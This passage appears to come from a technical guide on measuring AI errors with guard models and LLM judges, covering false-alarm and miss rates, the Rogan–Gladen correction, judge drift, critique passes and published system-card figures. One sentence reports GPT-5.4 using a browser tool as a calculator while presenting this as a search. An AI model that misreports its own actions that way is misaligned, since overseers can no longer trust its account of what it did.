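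The catch rate also varies between categories. For hate and harassment, the category closest to the everyday meaning of toxicity, Iris caught 85.0% of 113 requests and 94.9% of 59 responses. For requests about chemical weapons, it caught 61.1%, less than the best competitor. All the test conversations are in English and none involve tools. The developers advise teams to choose a threshold using labelled samples of their own traffic. If harmful messages are rare in that traffic, a 5% false-alarm rate would make most flags false.

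### Misses and false alarms on the same items

F1 can hide a large difference in false alarms between guard models. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report that their guard model almost equals the best open guard model on F1 but raises less than half as many false alarms.

Safety-Flag (Hu, September 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. It combines about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and requires a yes-or-no decision from every model.

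| Model | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Two items illustrate these rates. In one, a person writes that coming out to their parents was very hard but also freeing. Llama and Mistral flag it, although it is harmless. The other item reads "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Gemma and Mistral flag it, but OLMo does not. The sentence contains no slur, so a word list would probably miss it too.

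Dedicated guard models had fewer false alarms than the general models, whose false alarm rate averaged 32.9% on the six benchmarks Hu used for this comparison. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed involve harms it was not built to detect.

Hu also estimates which model is cheapest to use, with *b* as the base rate of harmful items and *k* as the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

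cost = (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate + *b* × *k* × miss rate

If 5% of items are harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo scores 0.12 and the larger Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.18, where lower is better. OLMo therefore looks better despite missing more than half of the harmful items. However, a detector that never flags anything would score 0.05, so an operator who weights the errors equally when harm is rare will prefer no detector to either model. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen scores best at 0.22, compared with 0.36 for OLMo and 0.50 for the detector that never flags anything.

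Sending uncertain cases to people helps some models more than others. When a reviewer takes the half of the items the model is least confident about, Gemma's error rate on the rest falls from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's falls only to 24.7%, because it is often confident when it is wrong.

Most of the models in Safety-Flag are small and date from 2024, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rates also depend on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in twelve comparisons across all the models tested. In four of these, all involving Gemma or OLMo, the model changed from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse.

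### Tests on social-media posts

Balanced tests like Safety-Flag don't show how a detector behaves when nearly everything is harmless. ModerationBench, the test from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, includes a random sample of about 1,000 Bluesky posts. The posts are written by people, not AI models, and often include images. Chatbot answers are usually longer and more polite, so the rates below are not estimates for a chatbot.

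Human annotators flagged 2.4% of the random posts, or about 24. The table shows how models did with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The false-alarm rates are approximations calculated from the published precision and catch rates.

| Detector | Harmful posts caught | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67% | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58% | 31% | 3% |
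| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Shieldstral | 96% | 7% | 33% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0% |

Each harmful post changes the catch rate by about four points because there are so few of them, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is only two posts. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because they come from about 970 posts.

Shieldstral's result partly reflects how the researchers ran it. They asked it about each of ten labels separately and flagged a post if any score reached 0.5, which gave every harmless post ten chances to cause a false alarm. If each question had a 4% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about a third of harmless posts would be flagged. Iris also combines several scores, but its developers applied the 5% limit to the highest of its 14 scores, so their figure already includes this effect.

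The models flagged far more posts when the researchers replaced the detailed policy with short label definitions and past moderation decisions. With ten typical examples of each label, four of the open models flagged between 21% and 28% of the random posts. When the researchers instead chose the past decisions most similar to each new post, the same four flagged between 33% and 55%. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% with every choice of examples.

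Similar examples seem to have misled the models here rather than helped them. The closest violations to a harmless joke may be cruel jokes on the same subject, and a model that matches surface features will flag the harmless joke too. Across all the models and methods, 43% of the false alarms were for rudeness. Detailed written rules, by contrast, roughly halved the flagging rates compared with bare label definitions.

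*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) also tests models on Bluesky posts, with better results. Three open models caught 81% to 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 0% to 9% of acceptable posts. Four proprietary models caught 72% to 98% and wrongly flagged 1% to 7%. The models were better at passing acceptable posts than at catching rude ones, but better at catching intolerance and threats than at passing posts without them.

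A closed model's provider can also block requests to check content. Gemini's provider blocked up to 0.7% of requests on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but 11.4% in one test where the prompt contained past examples, probably because those examples were explicit. Like a judge's timeouts, these blocked requests should count as failed checks.

Missing context is another source of error. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) had annotators review posts that Bluesky had flagged. They agreed with the flag for 90.9% of posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of replies, which they saw without the post being answered. Similarly, a detector that reads only a chatbot's response cannot tell whether "Yes, all of them" is a harmless answer to a question about which windows to close or a toxic answer to a question about which immigrants deserve to die.

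### Dialect and identity terms

False alarms don't affect all users equally. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that academic classifiers flag African-American English too often, and Hartmann and colleagues report the same pattern for Perspective. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that Perspective also flags reclaimed slurs too often and misses some hatred aimed at the same groups.

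A likely cause is that the classifier relies on individual words. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. Annotators can add to the problem by mistaking an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. Nobody outside Jigsaw can determine how much each cause contributes, because Jigsaw has not documented who its annotators were or what instructions they followed.

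Errors differ between languages too. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A single threshold between those scores would flag only the English insult.

These errors can carry over into language models. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, which also removed harmless text written in African-American English or by gay writers. They then used Perspective to measure the toxicity of the finished model. A model that had learned to avoid this harmless text would score well, so the test could not reveal the problem.

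Newer detectors still have trouble with text about identity. The two models that flagged the coming-out sentence in Safety-Flag made much the same mistake that Perspective had made years earlier. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, two of its researchers, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, compared seven moderation models. The models often disagreed about identical hate speech, with especially large differences for some demographic groups, so a group's protection depends partly on which model a company buys.

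There is less evidence on dialect for recent systems. Safety-Flag gives no separate results by dialect or group, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* leaves bias to future work, and Iris's developers break their results down only by type of harm. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% could hide a large gap between groups, such as 20% on the tenth of harmless messages written in one dialect and 3.3% on the rest. To detect such a gap, an operator must label enough harmless messages from each group and calculate the rates separately.

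### Disagreement over labels and policies

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on who labelled the test data. Ovalle and colleagues compared the jury of language models that labelled Iris's training data with the majority vote of three human annotators. The jury's labels matched the human majority on 88% of 2,574 requests and 83% of 4,274 responses.

The 93.2% catch rate on responses was also measured against model labels, this time from a different panel of three language models. The developers don't report how often that panel agreed with people. If language models tend to make similar judgments, Iris may agree with the panel more often than it would with human reviewers.

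Differences between policies matter even more. Ovalle and colleagues ran Iris on ten public test sets, each labelled according to its own policy. They then removed the 16% of items whose labels conflicted with Iris's policy, according to both DeepSeek and GLM. Most of the removed items had been labelled harmful. The table gives the average F1, in percent, before and after the removal.

| | Requests, all items | Requests, filtered | Responses, all items | Responses, filtered |
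|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 81.6 | 94.1 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| Shieldstral | 81.9 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 |

Shieldstral is slightly ahead of Iris on requests and clearly ahead on responses. After the developers remove the disputed items, Iris leads on both, with no change to either model. The filtered figures are fair for a team that wants Iris's policy, but the unfiltered ones are more useful to a team whose policy is closer to those of the original test sets.

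Training data has a similar effect. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same kind of guard model on three datasets in turn and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 for unsafe prompts, in percent.

| Trained on | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
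| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version does best on the dataset it was trained on. Performance drops on other datasets partly because their subjects and style differ, as with the probes that did badly on new medical questions, and partly because they are labeled using different definitions of unsafe content.

A shared written policy reduces these differences without removing them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 read the same Bluesky policy and usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was low (kappa of 0.27). When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.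 A better detector cannot settle such cases, so the company has to decide what its policy means, add that decision to the written rules, and relabel its test examples to match.

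## Estimating the true error rate from flags

If a detector flags 6% of responses, the true error rate may be higher or lower than 6%. Missed errors lower the flagged share and false alarms raise it, and the two rarely cancel out. An operator who knows the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate can correct for both.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let *c* be the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, as before. The flagged share *s* consists of hits and false alarms:

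*s* = *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives the true error rate:

*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a detector flags 6% of responses, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct responses. The true error rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 2.6%. In 100,000 responses, the 6,000 flags would include about 2,100 real errors and 3,900 false alarms, and the detector would miss about 530 errors.

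The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 5%, the estimate halves to 1.3%. At 6% the estimate is zero, and above 6% it is negative.

The flagged share is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. For this detector, it equals the true error rate when that rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *c*), or 16.7%. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) ran the model Nemotron-3-Super on 898 hand-labelled discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model flagged 101 of the 202 toxic discussions and none of the others, so the flagged share was too low, at 11.2% compared with a true rate of 22.5%.

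### Labelling a sample by hand

The two rates come from a sample that people have labelled. If the detector flags 80 of 100 wrong responses and 40 of 1,000 acceptable ones, its catch rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 4%.

Reviewers who see only flagged responses can calculate precision but not the catch rate, because they never see the errors that went unflagged. They have to label unflagged responses too and weight the results. Suppose they label 500 of the 6,000 flagged responses and 500 of the 94,000 unflagged ones.

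| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 175 | 3 |
| Estimated errors in the group | 2,100 | 564 |

The estimated error rate is 2.7%, and the detector caught about 79% of the errors (2,100 of 2,664). Without the weighting, it would appear to have caught 98% (175 of 178).

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, which contained only three errors. The 95% interval for 3 out of 500 runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%, or about 120 to 1,640 missed errors. The uncertainty in the flagged group is only about 250 errors in either direction, so the next responses to be labeled should be unflagged ones.

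Reviewers should also label responses without seeing the detector's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations that should come from a fixed catalogue, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls people's labels towards the judge's. Rahman and colleagues' annotators also saw the model's label and explanation when they reviewed the threads most likely to be mislabelled.

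### The GitHub audit

Rahman and colleagues used a small language model to label 124,757 GitHub discussions as toxic or not toxic. A second program flagged 1,874 labels as likely to be wrong, and people reviewed those. The researchers then checked a sample of 5,000 of the remaining labels.

| Model's label | Checked | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.4% to 7.1% |
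| Not toxic | 4,800 | 4 | 0.083% | 0.02% to 0.21% |

The reported 3.5% "false-positive rate" is the share of toxic labels that were wrong, which is one minus precision. A false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic threads that were labelled toxic. The model labelled 805 threads toxic in the collection, so 3.5% of those is at most about 28 false positives among roughly 122,000 non-toxic threads, or 0.02%. Using 3.5% as the false-positive rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative toxicity rate, because 3.5% is larger than the 0.65% of threads the model labelled toxic.

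The 0.083% that the researchers call a false-negative rate is four misses in 4,800 threads, which is likewise not the share of toxic threads that the model missed. At that rate, the model missed about 100 toxic threads in the full set of unreviewed threads, where it correctly found fewer than 780. It therefore missed about 12% of the toxic threads there, with an interval of roughly 4% to 25%. Adding the estimated misses and removing the false alarms would raise the study's overall toxicity rate from 0.76% to about 0.82%.

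### Carrying the uncertainty through

A corrected rate is uncertain because the flagged share, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate all come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources:

variance of *b* = [*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *b*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of responses the detector scored, *m*₀ the number of acceptable responses that people labelled, and *m*₁ the number of wrong ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples, which the figures below leave out.)

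In the 2.6% example, labelling 100 acceptable responses and 100 errors gives an interval from zero to 7.6%. With 1,000 acceptable responses and 100 errors, the interval narrows to 1.0% to 4.2%. Labelling 900 more errors would barely change it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

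Simulation can replace the formula. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge looks for similar points in different reviews of the same scientific paper. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The researchers redrew the papers and both of the judge's rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results. If the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs, they reported zero, which means only that false alarms could explain all the matches.

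The correction can fail completely with too few labels. In the catalogue study, one false-alarm estimate relied on three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

### When a plain count is better

If the labelled responses are a random sample of current traffic, an operator can also use prediction-powered inference. This method measures how far the detector overstates the error rate in the sample and subtracts the difference from the flagged share of all traffic. For example, if the detector flags 60 of 1,000 labelled responses and people find errors in 26 of the 1,000, the detector overstates the rate by 3.4 percentage points. If it flags 6% of all traffic, the corrected rate is again 2.6%.

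*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. It also describes a tuned version that gives the detector less weight when its flags predict the true labels poorly. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with 1,000 randomly chosen responses labelled by hand and 100,000 scored by the detector.

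| Method | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.3 |
| Counting the errors in the labelled sample | ±1.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.9 |

Counting the labelled errors and ignoring the detector gives a more precise estimate than two of the three corrections. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested would have improved on the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did improve on them in an easier test. For an operator with a thousand fresh random labels, a detector like the one in the example is more useful for finding individual errors than for estimating how many there are.

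Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labelled set has a different error rate from live traffic, as happens when a test set contains extra errors. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased on such a set. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased as long as the detector has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on the labelled set as on live traffic.

A judge's error rates may change when the monitored model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single pair of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference,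 with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

The correction made the comparison worse because it divides by *c* − *f*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by about 1.3 points when *c* − *f* is 0.76, but can move it by about 11 points when *c* − *f* is 0.09. An operator who replaces the monitored model should therefore label some of the new model's responses before correcting its error rate.

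### Benchmarks with unreliable labels

Published catch rates can be wrong if the benchmark's labels are wrong. Many tests of hallucination detectors label answers automatically with ROUGE, a score for how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The city you are thinking of is the French capital, Paris" shares only one of its eleven words with the reference, so the test may label it a hallucination because of its low ROUGE score.

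Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-based labels with human judgments and found that ROUGE wrongly marks many correct answers as hallucinations. When they labelled answers with a judge model, which agreed better with people, the scores of several established detectors fell by as much as 45.9%. They also found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex detectors. Long answers tend to share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference, so a detector can score well under ROUGE partly by detecting length. Rates from such a benchmark are therefore unsuitable for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

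### Drift and alert limits

Small changes in a low error rate take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the true rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. An operator with a perfect detector needs about 7,750 scored responses before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alert. A service that scores 5% of its traffic would have to generate about 155,000 responses in each period to score that many.

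With the 80% catch rate and 4% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% moves the flagged share only from 4.76% to 5.14%. The operator needs about 51,000 scored responses in each period to detect that change, assuming the detector's rates stay fixed. If the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 4.5% while the error rate stayed at 1%, the flagged share would reach 5.26%, a larger increase than the one caused by the extra errors.

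Checking too often also causes false alerts. A test with a 5% risk of a false alert has that risk each time it runs, so the total risk grows with every check. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard test after every new observation and got alerts on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the scores have changed. If they haven't, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the team looks. The team can therefore set an alert at 20 units, but the limit has to be higher if the software tracks several measures at once.

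An alert still doesn't show whether the monitored model or the judge has changed. Li's system regularly gives the judge a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people have labelled. The monitored model cannot affect these items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash without notifying the monitoring system, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which also triggered alerts on ordinary traffic, the system identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

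The system has to rescore anchors often enough to detect a new judge before, or soon after, the ordinary alert goes off. If both alerts go off close together, the system always attributes them to the judge, so it can miss a real decline that happens at the same time.

Operators can also test a new judge before using it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three open judge models with their successors on machine-learning research proposals. The newer judges were not consistently stricter, and the newer Qwen judge was more lenient. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so a team that read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

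Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 judge calls on labelled items. If the new judge's scores have all shifted by a similar amount, correcting for the shift is enough. If the judge ranks the items in a different order, the team has to rescore its old data. If it gives most items the same score, the team should not use it. The labelled items should resemble the operator's traffic, because a judge's performance can vary by task. The same Mistral judge could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

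### OpenAI's production measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a grading model with web access to check answers to prompts that represented real ChatGPT use. The grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3, according to a chart from OpenAI. Both figures are flag rates that have not been corrected for the grader's mistakes.

People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did. The card doesn't give the grader's catch rate or false-alarm rate, so readers can't correct the reported error rates for the grader's mistakes.

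It also doesn't describe how OpenAI chose the claims for this check, and they were probably not a random sample. GPT-4o had the highest share of flagged claims among the four models in the chart, at 12.9%. In a random sample, errors that only the grader reported could therefore explain at most about half of the 25% disagreement. The rest would be claims that people called wrong and the grader accepted, which does not fit well with OpenAI's finding.

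The grader's false-alarm rate, which OpenAI did not publish, also affects the size of the improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate is 65% lower than o3's. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct claims from both models, the real reduction is 77%, whatever the catch rate. The newer model would be better in either case.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI instead used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. OpenAI warns that these error rates should be much higher than in production. The choice of conversations probably also favours Astra over earlier models, since those models had already failed on them.

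OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the same kind of test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the separate hallucination rate in Astra's launch post went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and setup, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a margin of error or tell whether chance could explain a difference of 2.2 points.

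The choice of prompts affects the measured rate even more for harmful content. A grader marked 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses to deliberately difficult prompts as breaking the harassment policy. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056%, about 300 times lower, by replaying a representative set of recent conversations with GPT-5.5.

Graders can also make a new model look worse than it is. On the difficult prompts, the share of responses marked as hateful rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

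OpenAI tests its forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the method is unsuitable for behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 in every 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 35.2.

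A forecast can match the later measurement even if the grader is inaccurate, because both would contain the same false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.056% of harmless responses as harassment, those flags would account for GPT-5.5's entire estimated harassment rate even if the model never broke the policy.

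## Critique passes that add no new evidence

A detector can flag a bad answer but can't fix it. In a critique pass, a model looks for faults in the draft and rewrites it before the user sees it. Almost any team can add this step because it needs no search engine, labelled data or access to the model's activations, but it can also make correct answers worse.

### The loop and its arithmetic

Most systems use the same loop:

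1. A model writes a draft.
2. The same model, or another one, reads the question and the draft and lists faults.
3. A model rewrites the draft using that list.
4. The software delivers the new version or goes back to step 2.

The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the critic reports no more faults. Each round adds two model calls, so two rounds turn one call into five.

A critique pass corrects no errors if the critic approves every answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case with OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. The model had to decide whether to keep or change each of its answers. It chose to keep 869, and the software kept 432 more by default. Revision corrected none of the 786 wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones.

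Zhang tested 29 open models and measured two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right first answers that it spoils. If *b* is the share of first answers that are wrong, then:

change in accuracy = *b* × recovery rate − (1 − *b*) × harm rate

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change, in points |
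|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes-or-no questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, and the larger one spoils far fewer right answers. Yet only the smaller one gains, because it had many more errors to correct. At the larger model's rates, revision helps only if more than 13.5% of first answers are wrong, and 10.7% were. (The smaller model's 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Meta reported about 84% for it on the same problems. Some of its gain may come from a second chance after a badly run first attempt.)

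As models improve, it gets harder for revision to raise accuracy, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If 2% of an assistant's answers are wrong and revision corrects 35% of those, accuracy falls if revision also spoils more than about 0.7% of the right answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task.

### Self-Refine

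Self-Refine (2023) is the best-known version of the loop. One model writes, criticises and rewrites, with no extra training, until it meets a stopping condition. In one of its reported successes, the score rose from 44 to 67 on a writing task that requires the model to include a given set of concepts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced this gain to the feedback prompt, which explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1 and used seven calls instead of one. A team that sees a large gain from a critique pass should therefore try moving the critic's instructions into the original prompt.

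### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the open-ended critique with specific questions. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.

1. The model reads the draft and writes check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
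2. It answers the questions in a new prompt that does not contain the draft.
3. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, so both names go.

The second step leaves the draft out of the prompt because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when they are in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama 65B on 56 questions of this kind.

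| Version | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Checks with the draft visible | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered separately | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The most precise version cut the number of wrong names by 77%, but it also cut the number of right names by 36%. That trade suits someone who will act on every name, but not someone who needs a complete list. Separate checks did not cause this loss on another test, with questions that have several short answers, where they raised precision from 40% to 50% and the share of correct answers found from 38% to 46%.

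Chain-of-Verification in this form is a critique pass rather than a verification pass, because every answer comes from the model's own memory. If the model has learned that Clinton was born in New York, it will probably give the same answer in a new prompt. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can approve wrong answers for this reason, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model makes every time.

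### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) applied critique and revision to harmful content. A model answered a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticised its answer using a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrote it. Anthropic repeated these steps with different principles and trained the model on the rewritten answers, so users did not have to wait for a critique.

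Automatic scores for harmlessness rose with each revision. Small models revised their answers better with a critique, but large models did about as well without one. Anthropic also found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answer was less harmful.

This tolerance for bad critiques probably depends on the goal. A model can make an abusive reply milder without identifying exactly what was wrong with it, but it can't correct a wrong date that way.

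### Right answers turned wrong

The main evidence against critique passes comes from Huang and colleagues, who had each model answer a question, review its own reasoning for problems, and answer again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
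| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The fall from 75.8% to 38.1% occurred on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options often sound relevant. Asking the model to find problems seems to push it towards another option. GPT-4's scores changed less, but they come from only 200 questions per test, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

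Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Revision ended as soon as the model was right, so it could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Each of those questions has five options, however, and a program starting from the same answers would reach about 88% by replacing each wrong one with a random new option, twice if necessary. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from knowing which answers were wrong.

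Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for a benefit of criticism. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems, and accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% with nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A critique pass can fail because the model doesn't notice an error or can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first faulty step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

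People without special expertise almost always agreed on the faulty step. The best of five models, GPT-4, found it in 52.9% of cases.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the error and had it continue from there with a new step. Across five tasks, it corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and made between 0% and 11% of the right ones wrong. When it restarted from a random step instead, it corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers. Knowing the location clearly helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with it, so the claim that models "can correct" errors is overstated.

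Even with a perfect error-finder, revision can make an accurate model worse, because it can spoil right answers that the model reached through a faulty step. On a task about tracking swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that revision would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. Those estimates rest on about 45 right answers, so the second figure is rough.

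Tyen and colleagues trained a separate, small classifier to locate errors, and it beat a much larger prompted model on four of the five tasks. But its accuracy was at most 38%, and they estimate that errors must be located with about 60% to 70% accuracy before the gains from revision outweigh the losses on most tasks.

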